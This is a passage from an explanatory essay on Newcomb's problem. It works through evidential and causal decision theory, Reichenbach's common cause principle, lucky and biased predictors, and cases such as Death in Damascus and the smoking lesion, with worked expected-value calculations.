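# Can a Prediction of Your Choice Matter When Nothing Causes Both?

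## What would it take for a prediction to matter to a choice?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent must take either one box or two, and the contents of one box depend on an earlier prediction of that choice. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed about it ever since, because two rules of choice that agree in almost all everyday decisions give opposite answers to it.

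In most versions of the story, the predictor succeeds because something about the agent, such as her way of thinking or the state of her brain, leads her to choose as she does, and the predictor has found signs of it beforehand. A single earlier fact therefore explains both the prediction and the choice. Philosophers have also described cases with no such fact, where the prediction comes true by luck, for example, or because a law of nature guarantees the match. Whether the agent should still take the prediction into account in those cases depends on why she should in the standard one, and the two rules already differ on that.

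### The boxes and the dominance argument

*Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) describes a predictor who is right about 99% of the time. You see a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before you choose, the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected you to take both. You know all of this when you choose.

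| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing does better in each column. If the million is there, you leave with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, you leave with $1,000 instead of nothing. One option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and the dominance argument for two-boxing is that you should never pass over such an option. But the case for one-boxing looks just as plain when you consider the story as a whole, because nearly everyone who takes one box becomes a millionaire and nearly everyone who takes both goes home with $1,000.

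Neither argument persuades everybody. When *Scientific American* ran the problem in 1973, hundreds of readers wrote in. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a follow-up column by Gardner, the magazine's mathematical columnist, included Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it. Eighty-nine of the writers would take one box, 37 would take both, and the other 22 proposed to cheat or thought the story impossible.

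### The evidential calculation

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the option whose choice would be the best news. To find it, you take a weighted average of the outcomes each option might have, and for the weights you use the probability of each outcome given that option:

V(A) = Σⱼ v(Oⱼ) × P(Oⱼ | A)

Here A is an option, and O₁, O₂ and so on are its possible outcomes. The value of outcome Oⱼ is v(Oⱼ), which in this problem is a sum of money. P(Oⱼ | A) is the probability you give to that outcome given that you choose A; in general, P(X | Y) equals P(X and Y) divided by P(Y). Σⱼ means adding up the products for all the outcomes. The total, V(A), measures how much you would welcome the news that you were going to choose A.

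With a 99% predictor, the two totals are:

V(one box) = $1,000,000 × 0.99 + $0 × 0.01 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = $1,001,000 × 0.01 + $1,000 × 0.99 = $11,000

So EDT favours one box by a very wide margin, and it would still favour one box with a far worse predictor. Let p be the predictor's reliability, the probability that the prediction is right given each option you might take. One-boxing then has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p. The two are equal when p is 0.5005, so EDT favours one box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss, provided p is above that threshold. The philosopher David Lewis (1979) gives the general rule in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. If r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one, the two theories recommend different choices when the reliability,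 averaged over the two options, exceeds (1 + r)/2.

### The causal calculation

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the option with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever your choice does not influence. Lewis, who defended it, put this into a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out alongside its rivals:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × v(Kᵢ and A)

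Each Kᵢ is a full hypothesis about whether and how the things you care about depend on what you do now. P(Kᵢ) is the probability you give that hypothesis, and v(Kᵢ and A) is the value of choosing A if the hypothesis is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses. U(A) measures how well A would serve you. P(Kᵢ) is an unconditional probability. It stays the same whichever option you are assessing, because your choice has no influence over which hypothesis is true.

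In Newcomb's problem only two hypotheses matter, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Call the probability that it is full f. Then:

U(one box) = $1,000,000 × f + $0 × (1 − f) = $1,000,000 × f

U(both boxes) = $1,001,000 × f + $1,000 × (1 − f) = $1,000,000 × f + $1,000

Two-boxing is exactly $1,000 better whatever the value of f. If you are fairly sure that you will take both boxes, you might set f at 0.01. You then expect $11,000 on average, the same figure as in the evidential sum, but you also expect that taking one box would have given you $10,000. Followers of CDT don't expect to outwit the predictor. Nozick told Gardner's readers that someone who accepts the dominance argument believes he will end up with only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes.

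Causal decision theorists have written their formula in other ways. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting outcomes by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, then S would be the case", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978. Because the prediction came before the choice, the conditional "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one box" is as probable as a one-box prediction, so the formula gives the same $1,000 advantage. Price gets the same result in a similar way, using a "causal probability" that differs from an outcome's ordinary probability only where the act influences the outcome.

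### When dominance reasoning goes wrong

Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning sometimes fails. Suppose a student who would enjoy an evening off reasons that studying is a waste whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she goes out. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. On the evidential diagnosis, passing is more probable given that she studies. On the causal diagnosis, studying would help her pass. Both are true of the exam, so nobody has to choose between them. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the dispute between the two theories to this difference. EDT requires the states in a decision table to be probabilistically independent of the options, while CDT requires them to be causally independent. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the options but not probabilistically independent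 of them.

Many of the letter-writers saw this and redrew the table. If the columns are "he predicts correctly" and "he predicts incorrectly", one-boxing yields $1,000,000 or nothing, and two-boxing yields $1,000 or $1,001,000. Neither option now dominates the other, and each column's probability is the same whichever option you choose. Nozick once thought this kind of independence determined whether dominance applies, but he gave up that view because of a case about a son who does not know which of two men was his father. One of the men died in his thirties of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards scholarship. The son would slightly prefer an academic life to a career in baseball. Nozick thought that if the son chose baseball to make it less likely that he has the gene, his reasoning would be "perfectly wild", though the choice would change his estimate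 of who his father was, because it could not change which man that was.

That is strong evidence that a mere correlation between an act and a state of the world need not give a reason to act. But it does not settle the argument about the boxes, as Nozick acknowledged. Whatever makes the other case obvious and the boxes puzzling might also be a reason to decide the two cases differently.

### The common cause in the usual story

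The son's case and the standard Newcomb story have the same causal structure. In Nozick's version, the predictor measures the state of people's brains before he fills the box. The philosopher Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, specifies a brain scan that looks for a neural property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. The agent's character, or its physical basis E, influences both the prediction and the choice, and neither of these influences the other.

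A common cause of two events is an earlier factor that influences both of them. The idea owes its exact form to Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science whose book *The Direction of Time* appeared in 1956, after his death. Two events A and B are positively correlated when P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), that is, when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Reichenbach held that in such a case either one event causes the other or the two have a common cause C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) lists what he required of C. The main condition is:

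P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The same equation must hold with "not C" in place of C, and both A and B must be more probable when C is present than when it is absent. The equation defines screening off. A factor screens off two events from each other if, once you know about the factor, learning that one event occurred tells you nothing more about the other.

In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a theatre troupe fall ill on the same night more often than chance would suggest, because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose that the food is bad on one night in ten, and that each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 when it is bad and 0.1 when it is good. Each actor is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. Yet if you already know that tonight's food was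 bad, learning that the lady is ill does not change your estimate of 0.8 for the probability that the man is ill.

The agent's character can also correlate the prediction with the choice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that half of all players have E, that 99.5% of those with E take one box, and that 99.5% of those without it take both. Suppose also that the scan is right about E 99.5% of the time, and that its errors are independent of the player's later choice. Among players with E, the probability that someone takes one box and the predictor foresees it is 0.995 × 0.995, or 0.990025. Among players without E, it is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025. The average over all players is about 0.495, compared with 0.25 if prediction and choice were independent. A player who takes one box therefore finds the million with a probability of just over 0.99, as in the standard story. But if a player learns that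 she has E, her choice is no longer evidence about the opaque box, because the probability that it is full is 0.995 whether she takes one box or two.

For her, the evidential expected value is $995,000 for one box and $996,000 for both, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. The theories conflict only if the agent does not know her own character well enough and that character is already in place. Defenders of EDT base what they call the tickle defence on the first condition. The second matters because someone who learned years ahead that a predictor was coming could train herself to be a one-boxer, and the training would influence the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can approve of this training and still maintain that one-boxing is a mistake when the day comes.

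### What she receives and what she should choose

A prediction can matter to an agent in two senses. It is payoff-relevant when its content changes what the agent receives, and choice-relevant when taking it into account changes which option is best.

The prediction in Newcomb's problem matters to the payoff on any theory, because whether you get a million dollars depends on it. Lewis showed how little else the problem needs. You can take or leave a thousand dollars. You may also get a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you get it. You get it only if a process that could serve to predict your choice has a result indicating that you will leave the thousand. The process may run before, during or after your choice, and nobody has to form a belief based on its result, as long as the result determines whether you get the money. Lewis's conditions don't specify what makes the process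 reliable. The usual explanation is a common cause, but that isn't part of the problem as he defines it.

The prediction is also choice-relevant under EDT if the predictor's reliability is above 0.5005, but not under CDT. If you ignore the opaque box, you will take the extra $1,000. Considering the box doesn't change that choice under CDT, because two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead at every value of f. Under EDT, it leads you to take only the opaque box.

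Wells has a companion case, "Bluecomb", in which a judgement matters in one sense but not the other. An observer looks at you and puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that you have blue eyes. His judgement makes as much difference to your wealth as any prediction could. But you know the colour of your own eyes, and that knowledge screens off your choice from his judgement, so on both theories you should take both boxes. If blue-eyed people happened to take one box and everyone else took both, the one-boxers would be far richer, but nobody would conclude that they had chosen well. Wells uses this comparison against "Why ain'cha rich?", a popular argument for EDT on which the wealth of one-boxers shows that they are the rational ones. In his view, people with E get better opportunities, as the blue-eyed do.

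The comparison does show that wealth alone proves little. But an evidential decision theorist can reply that only the player in Bluecomb knows which group she belongs to, so only in Newcomb's problem is the choice itself a sign of the player's fortune. Lewis, who favored two-boxing, thought neither side could persuade the other on this point. Price quotes him as calling the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

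Under EDT, ignorance has odd effects. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to have as much money as possible. She will advise you to take both boxes whether it is full or empty, so you know her advice before she gives it. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* offers this as an argument for two-boxing: EDT favours one box even though you know that two are better in light of all the facts. Now suppose the predictor offers to let you look inside. Once you have seen the contents, EDT also favours both boxes, and a predictor who foresaw this has probably left the opaque one empty. A follower of EDT would therefore pay not to look, and Wells calculates that she would pay up to $799,000 if the predictor is right 90% of the time.

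Predictions can still be choice-relevant under CDT. In a case that Gibbard and Harper made famous, Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for you in the predicted city. Your choice doesn't affect where Death waits, but you should stay in Damascus if you think Death is in Aleppo, and ride to Aleppo if you think Death is in Damascus. Neither choice dominates the other, so which is better depends on what you think Death predicted, and that opinion shifts as you lean toward one city or the other. The prediction in Newcomb's problem lacks choice-relevance under CDT for a more specific reason: you can take the extra $1,000 whatever was predicted.

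### Another person in place of the predictor

Nothing in Lewis's conditions requires boxes, and the most familiar case that fits them has none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two people choose separately whether to cooperate with each other or to defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, then at the RAND Corporation, tried out a game of this form on two colleagues in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor invites each of two prisoners to confess and so betray the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a game has this structure whenever each player ranks the outcomes in a certain order: best to defect alone, next best for both to cooperate, then for both to defect, and worst to cooperate alone. The philosopher Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, which introduces a notion of equilibrium for players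 whose choices are correlated, gives these outcomes the values 3, 2, 1 and 0. In each cell your payoff comes first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets you 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Defection dominates for both players, so both end up with 1, when they would have had 2 if both had cooperated.

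Lewis argued that this is Newcomb's problem twice over, once for each player. Defecting is worth 1 to you whatever happens, like the thousand in the transparent box. The other player's cooperation is worth 2 to you and is out of your hands, like the million. And if you two think alike, the other player's choice can serve as a prediction of yours. Suppose that she is your psychological twin and that you are 99% sure she will do what you do. The evidential sums are:

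V(cooperate) = 2 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.01 = 1.98

V(defect) = 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99 = 1.02

In the causal calculation, let q be the probability that she cooperates. Then U(cooperate) is 2q and U(defect) is 3q + (1 − q), or 2q + 1. Defection is ahead by 1 at every value of q, just as two-boxing was ahead by $1,000 at every value of f. The only real difference is how alike the players must be for EDT to recommend cooperation. The small prize is now half the size of the large one, so by Lewis's rule the reliability must exceed 0.75. Two players who are only slightly alike therefore have no reason to cooperate on either theory.

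Twins also have a common cause, which is whatever made them think alike. But Lewis says the predictor could equally well be another sort of replica, such as a scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper, as long as it goes through the same steps as you do.

### Four ways to have no common cause

Reichenbach's principle, which casts doubt on whether a prediction could ever be reliable without a causal explanation, has known limits. If a dart may strike any point of a board at random, and the board has a small circle drawn inside a larger one, landing in the small circle is correlated with landing in the large one. Nothing that happens before the dart lands screens off this correlation, because it comes from the geometry. The usual response, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to confine the principle to events that are properly distinct,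 and it is hard to say exactly which those are. The principle also concerns kinds of event, not single occasions. On Reichenbach's figures, when both actors are ill, the probability that they ate bad food is about 0.88, so on roughly one such night in eight the two illnesses are a coincidence.

"No common cause" can mean four things. The prediction may match the choice by luck. The agent may know before she acts that her choice will match some other event, without knowing of anything that makes them match. The laws of nature may rule out a mismatch even though no earlier event influences both the prediction and the choice. Or the predictor and the agent may work through the same computation, so that logic guarantees they reach the same result.

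## Does a prediction matter if it was right by luck?

The simplest case with no common cause is a predictor who knows nothing about you. Suppose he tosses a coin before you arrive. On heads, he predicts that you will take one box and puts the million in the opaque box. On tails, he predicts that you will take both and leaves it empty. About half of his predictions come true. Whether or not a prediction comes true, it determines what you can win, so it affects your payoff as much as a prediction in the standard story does.

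It gives you no reason to change your choice, though. The opaque box has a 50% chance of being full whichever option you take, so the evidential sums are:

V(one box) = $1,000,000 × 0.5 + $0 × 0.5 = $500,000

V(both boxes) = $1,001,000 × 0.5 + $1,000 × 0.5 = $501,000

CDT gives the same two figures, because the probability that the box is full is 0.5. Both theories recommend taking both boxes, because doing so adds the $1,000 in the transparent one.

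When the predictor tosses a coin, two-boxers end up $1,000 ahead of one-boxers on average. One-boxers look better off only if you count just the players he got right, among whom every one-boxer has a million dollars and every two-boxer has $1,000. That comparison omits the other half of the players, the one-boxers who got nothing and the two-boxers who got $1,001,000. You could ignore them only if you knew before choosing that your own forecast was correct. If you had learned that from an oracle who sees what you will do, your belief would be what Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, calls foreknowledge, a belief about the future that the future event itself causes.

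### How good a predictor has to be

A high success rate is not enough to make one-boxing attractive under EDT. A predictor who always forecasts two-boxing never fills the opaque box. If nine players in ten take both boxes, he is right 90% of the time, but the opaque box is empty whatever you do, so you should take the $1,000.

What counts is how far the probability of a full box differs between your two options. Let a be the probability that the box is full given that you take one box, and b the probability that it is empty given that you take both. Then:

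V(one box) = $1,000,000 × a

V(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × (1 − b) + $1,000

One-boxing has the higher value when a − (1 − b) is greater than 0.001, meaning that the box is more likely to be full given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Equivalently, a + b must exceed 1.001, so the average of a and b must exceed 0.5005, which is the threshold Lewis's rule gives for these prizes.

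The coin-tosser has a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The predictor who never fills the box has a = 0 and b = 1. The average is 0.5 for both, just short of the threshold.

### Telling luck from skill

Players in these stories usually know the predictor's record but not how the predictor works. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a widely read online essay, the predictor is an alien superintelligence called Omega that has been right all 100 times. Someone guessing by coin toss could also have a perfect record, so the player has to judge how likely it is that Omega was just lucky.

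Bayes' theorem gives the answer once you say what you believed beforehand. Suppose you consider only two possibilities, a predictor who is right 99% of the time and a coin-tosser. Before you see any results, you put the odds in favour of skill at one to a million. A skilled predictor scores a hit with probability 0.99 and a coin-tosser with probability 0.5, so each hit multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.5, or 1.98. After n hits in a row:

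odds of skill = 1.98ⁿ ÷ 1,000,000

If s is the resulting probability that the predictor is skilled, the probability that its next prediction will be correct is 0.99 × s + 0.5 × (1 − s), or 0.5 + 0.49 × s. The evidential advantage of one-boxing is then $980,000 × s − $1,000.

| Hits in a row | Probability of skill | Expected reliability | Better option under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.5000 | Both boxes, by $999 |
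| 10 | 0.09% | 0.5005 (just under) | Both boxes, by $93 |
| 11 | 0.18% | 0.5009 | One box, by $794 |
| 20 | 46% | 0.726 | One box, by about $451,000 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.989 | One box, by about $978,000 |

EDT switches to one box at the eleventh hit, when you should still be more than 99.8% sure that the predictor is tossing coins. If he is, one-boxing costs you $1,000. If he is skilled, one-boxers can expect $979,000 more than two-boxers, so even a one in 546 chance of skill is enough to make up for the likely loss. CDT recommends both boxes in every row, because a longer record gives you better evidence that forecasts and choices are correlated, but no evidence that your choice affects what is in the box.

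Under these assumptions, a single miss greatly weakens the evidence of skill, partly because the only skilled predictor considered is nearly perfect. A miss multiplies the odds of skill by 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02, and the predictor needs about six more hits to make up for it. Leslie (1991) thinks there would be good grounds for one-boxing even if the predictor were wrong 15% of the time. Evidential calculations support this, giving an expected $850,000 for one box and $151,000 for both. Luck is still an implausible explanation for a long record with that error rate, since a coin-tosser gets 85 or more forecasts right out of 100 less than once in a trillion attempts.

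The calculation assumes that you would have heard about the misses too. Ten two-way forecasts can come out in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, so a swindler who sends a different sequence to each of 1,024 people will send one of them ten correct forecasts without any skill. If he introduces you to that person, her story is no evidence of his skill, because he was certain to have such a witness whether or not he could predict anything. The witness herself had only one chance in 1,024 of getting the perfect sequence from a swindler, so the run should raise her odds of skill just as it would with a coin-tosser. But swindlers are much more common than people who can see the future, and if her prior odds reflected that, ten hits will leave her thinking she has probably met a swindler, whose eleventh forecast is as likely to be wrong as right.

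It also matters whom the predictor was right about, because a predictor who never fills the opaque box would be right about any twenty two-boxers. A record is evidence that the box's contents vary with the choice only if it includes both one-boxers who found the million and two-boxers who did not.

### Mackie's lucky seer

In an early paper on the problem, *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) considers the possibility that the predictor, whom he calls "the seer", was right by luck. He cuts the large prize to $10,000. The small prize is now a tenth of the large one, so the threshold for one-boxing under EDT rises to 0.55. With the same prior odds, reaching it would take 18 correct predictions in a row.

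Mackie considers how the seer might have achieved his record. Perhaps he always puts the money in and removes it through a trapdoor when a player reaches for both boxes. Perhaps the choice acts backwards in time, or the seer has learned the player's habits from earlier games. In any of these cases, taking both boxes can lose the player the large prize, so she should take only one. If the seer hypnotises people into doing what he predicted, the player has no real choice and advice is useless to her. If he reads character, a player with time to prepare should make herself into a one-boxer or, better still if the seer can be fooled, into someone who seems to be one until the last moment.

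The seer may also have been right so far by coincidence. In that case nothing connects the player's present move with what is in the box, and Mackie thinks she should take both. His overall conclusion is that the kind of situation people have in mind when they argue about the paradox "simply cannot occur". He thinks the puzzle goes away once the story includes an explanation of the seer's success.

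His verdict on the lucky seer is right for a player who knows that it was luck. But a player who knows only the record can't assume that, and the assumption becomes less reasonable as the record grows. After thirty correct predictions, a player who started with odds of a million to one against skill should be nearly certain that the seer wasn't just guessing. If he was guessing all along, a player who follows EDT will leave $1,000 behind because she made a reasonable inference from misleading evidence.

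The blog post *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho 2025) defends Mackie's conclusion with an argument that would block this inference. On this view, you can rationally believe that the prediction will match your act only if you know both, or if you know of some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism bypasses your deliberation, you aren't really making a decision, but if your deliberation still determines your act, you can't know about the match before you know what you will do. This argument has some force against a supposedly infallible predictor, but much less against one who is right 51% of the time, which is all that EDT requires with the usual prizes. People often predict their friends' decisions more accurately than that, even though their friends deliberate. You also don't need to know what the mechanism is, because a long run of correct predictions can be good evidence that there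 is one, just as a doctor can be sure that a drug works before anyone knows how.

### Coincidences that call for a cause

Reichenbach's principle is meant to justify inferring a hidden mechanism from a long run of correct predictions. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, quotes Reichenbach's short version: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." For example, if both lamps in a room go out at the same moment, people look for a blown fuse.

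In Newcomb's problem, the principle seems to imply that if your choice and the prediction are correlated, something earlier caused both. Your choice comes too late to cause the prediction, and the prediction doesn't cause your choice because you don't know what it is. The principle still allows for lucky predictions because it is about probabilities, and a run of correct predictions made by tossing a coin doesn't change the probability that the next one will be right. But it would rule out a predictor who was reliably right without any causal explanation.

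Certain quantum experiments seem to break the principle. The philosopher Elliott Sober thought that tides and groceries were enough. In *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), he argues that any two quantities that rise steadily over time will be correlated, even if they have nothing to do with each other. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, a later discussion of the argument, reproduces Sober's made-up figures for eight years:

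| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Price of bread in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.625 |

Sea level and the price of bread are both above average in the last four years. If you pick a year at random, each has a probability of 1/2 of being above average. If they were independent, both would be above average with a probability of 1/4, but the actual probability is 1/2, so the correlation is as strong as it could be. Yet the two rise for separate reasons. Neither causes the other, and Sober stipulates that the trends have no common cause. The correlation isn't due to the sample either, because the same pattern would appear over a longer period.

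### The baker and the calendar

Suppose a British baker owns a house in Venice that suffers £50,000 of damage in any year when the sea level is above average. He is about to set the price of bread. For simplicity, his price is the national price, and he can set it either high (above the average) or low. The high price will earn him £1,000 more.

First imagine that he has lost all track of time. He thinks he is equally likely to be in any of the eight years, and he expects his price to go with the sea level as prices did in the table. A high price would then mean that his house floods, and a low price that it doesn't:

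V(high price) = £1,000 − £50,000 = −£49,000

V(low price) = £0

According to EDT, he should sell his bread cheaply, although this will not hold back the sea. According to CDT, he should charge the high price, because he will be £1,000 better off whatever happens in Venice.

Now he looks at a calendar and sees that it is year 7. The sea will be high whatever he charges. The high price is still worth −£49,000, but the low price is now worth −£50,000, because charging it in year 7 is no evidence that the house will stay dry. If the calendar had shown year 2, the high price would have been worth £1,000 and the low price £0. Whatever date he sees, EDT and CDT both recommend the high price.

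The date screens off the price from the sea level. San Pedro also shows this with the table's frequencies. In the later years both quantities are certain to be above average, so the correlation vanishes. But the date is hardly a common cause of sea levels and bread prices, and San Pedro admits to having no idea how it could be one.

Real bakers know what year it is, so they never face this problem. Even a baker without a calendar would learn a good deal about the year from the cost of flour and last week's price. The old pattern also might not apply to him, because the prices in the table were set by people trying to sell bread, while he would be setting a low price in the hope of good news from Venice. Still, his case shows that a correlation can change what EDT recommends even without a common cause. It does so here because he doesn't know the year, and knowing it would remove the correlation.

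A predictor's record could arise in the same way. Suppose that for years 90% of players took both boxes, and a predictor forecast two-boxing 90% of the time without looking at anyone. Later 90% of players took one box, and the predictor, who had grown more cheerful for unrelated reasons, began to forecast one-boxing 90% of the time. In each period, the chance that a forecast is right is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Someone guessing by coin toss would be very unlikely to keep up that rate for long, so the test for luck would strongly indicate skill even though the predictor has none.

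If the two periods had the same number of players, a player who doesn't know which period she is in has an 82% chance of finding the million if she takes one box and an 18% chance if she takes both. EDT recommends taking one box, because its expected value is $820,000, compared with $181,000 for both. If she knows she is in the later period, the box is 90% likely to be full whatever she does, and the expected values are $900,000 for one box and $901,000 for both. A player who wants to know whether a predictor's record is relevant to her own choice should therefore ask whether the predictor does better than someone who knew only the date.

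### Is the correlation real?

Several philosophers have tried to defend Reichenbach's principle by denying that sea levels and bread prices are correlated in the relevant sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this reply with an urn of black and white balls. If you draw balls at random, and one draw has no influence on the next, the share of black balls in your sample is a good estimate of the probability of drawing black. But if the sea level is high this year, it will almost certainly be high next year, so eight yearly readings are not like eight independent draws. The frequencies in the table therefore don't estimate any stable probability, and there are no grounds for claiming that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), which must be true for the principle to apply.

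Kevin Hoover replied this way in 2003. By San Pedro's account, he distinguished associations, which belong to a sample, from correlations, which belong to the probability model behind it, and held that Sober had shown only an association. Daniel Steel disagreed the same year. Two quantities that are independent within each of two populations can be dependent when the populations are mixed, and the resulting probabilities are legitimate. Steel therefore accepted Sober's example as a real, though artificial, exception to the principle. The cheerful predictor's record also mixes two populations, early players and late ones.

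San Pedro agrees with Steel that the correlation is genuine but denies that it refutes Reichenbach's principle, which was about improbable coincidences. When two quantities both rise throughout a period, both will be above average towards the end of it. This follows from the way the data are put together, so there is no improbable coincidence for a cause to explain.

Excluding time series would also exclude many other cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an actor who is ill today is more likely than usual to be ill tomorrow, so even Reichenbach's own example of the theatre troupe might not qualify. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds faults both in attempts to explain away the example of bread prices and sea levels and in attempts to show that it has no practical consequences, and he proposes a reformulated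 principle. Hoffmann-Kolss (2024), in *Bread prices and sea levels*, treats the case as an accidental dependence, like the one between her own age and the average global temperature. She proposes that a model of causes is acceptable only if its causal relations would survive the addition of further variables. A supposed causal link between bread prices and sea levels fails this test because it does not survive adding the date as a variable.

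This dispute has limited bearing on decision theory, because Hoover's distinction is about probabilities in the world, whereas EDT uses the agent's own degrees of belief. A baker who has no idea what the date is can reasonably treat the price as a sign of the sea level, even if Hoover is right that no stable probability underlies the table. Once she knows the date, the correlation is of no use to her, even if Steel is right that it is genuine.

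### When neither option dominates

In all the cases with boxes so far, CDT has recommended taking both without needing to know anything about the predictor. That is a feature of the prizes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example in which they are arranged differently. You may take one of three boxes, and a demon has filled them according to her prediction of your choice:

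| | She predicted red | She predicted green | She predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

No box is best in every column. If the demon rolled a die to choose among the three predictions, the red box is worth £103.33 on average and the other two £100 each, so both theories recommend red. If she is a good predictor, CDT's advice depends on what you are inclined to do. Leaning towards red is evidence that she predicted red, and once you think that prediction is more than twice as likely as green, the green box has the higher expected value. If you then lean towards green, the red box becomes better again. Someone who adjusts her opinions in small steps can end up undecided between the two, with probabilities of 2/3 for red and 1/3 for green, where each box is worth £110.

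The traveller in Death in Damascus has no dominant option either. Let survival have a value of 1 and death a value of 0, and let d be the probability that Death will be waiting in Damascus. Then:

U(stay in Damascus) = 1 − d

U(ride to Aleppo) = d

Suppose Death tosses a fair coin to choose the city. Then d is 0.5, and the traveller has an even chance of survival in either city. She learns nothing about the toss from leaning towards one city, so leaning doesn't change her reasoning. If the ride is tiring or the horse is expensive, she should stay in Damascus, and EDT gives the same answer.

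Now suppose the coin is biased and sends Death to Aleppo 60% of the time. She has a 60% chance of surviving if she stays in Damascus and a 40% chance if she rides to Aleppo. On both theories she should stay, and if the bias went the other way she should ride. Death's forecast is no more connected to her than the coin-tosser's was to the player in front of the boxes, and it would be right only by bad luck, but it still matters to her choice. In Newcomb's problem, a biased coin would change how much the player expects to win but not what she should do, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the coin lands heads or tails.

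With a Death who predicts well, d is no longer a fixed number that the traveller can look up. Suppose he is right 99% of the time, and let x be her own probability that she will ride to Aleppo. Then d is 0.99 × (1 − x) + 0.01 × x, which comes to 0.99 − 0.98x, and the causal values become:

U(stay in Damascus) = 0.01 + 0.98x

U(ride to Aleppo) = 0.99 − 0.98x

If she is sure she will stay, x is 0 and riding looks far better, at 0.99 against 0.01. If she is sure she will ride, staying looks better by the same margin. The two options look equal only when x is 0.5, where each city seems to offer an even chance. But as soon as she settles on either city, she has to expect that Death is already there.

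EDT doesn't go back and forth in this way. The probability that she survives is 0.01 given either that she stays or that she rides, so the price of the horse can settle which she should do.

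## What does a common cause contribute when there is one?

We need to know what a common cause does for each theory before we can judge what is lost when a prediction lacks one. Philosophers usually study this with medical examples instead of predictors. *Egan and Agents*, an essay that proposes a modified form of EDT, reports that people judge these cases more confidently than Newcomb's problem and that most philosophers have counted them in favour of CDT.

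### The smoking lesion

Imagine that smoking is harmless. A lesion, which 20% of people have from birth, causes lung cancer and also inclines people to smoke. Of those with the lesion, 90% smoke and 80% get cancer. Of those without it, 30% smoke and 10% get cancer. Among people who are alike with respect to the lesion, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are:

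| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 180 | 144 | 20 | 16 |
| No lesion | 240 | 24 | 560 | 56 |
| Everyone | 420 | 168 (40%) | 580 | 72 (12.4%) |

Ada would enjoy smoking. She knows all these figures but not whether she has the lesion. Let the pleasure of smoking be worth 1 to her and cancer −100. If she uses the bottom row of the table, the evidential sums are:

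V(smoke) = 1 − 100 × 0.40 = −39

V(abstain) = −100 × 0.124 = −12.4

So EDT seems to advise her not to smoke, although abstaining would do nothing to protect her.

In the causal calculation, the probability that she has the lesion is 0.2 whatever she does. Her probability of cancer is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.24, for both options:

U(smoke) = 1 − 100 × 0.24 = −23

U(abstain) = −100 × 0.24 = −24

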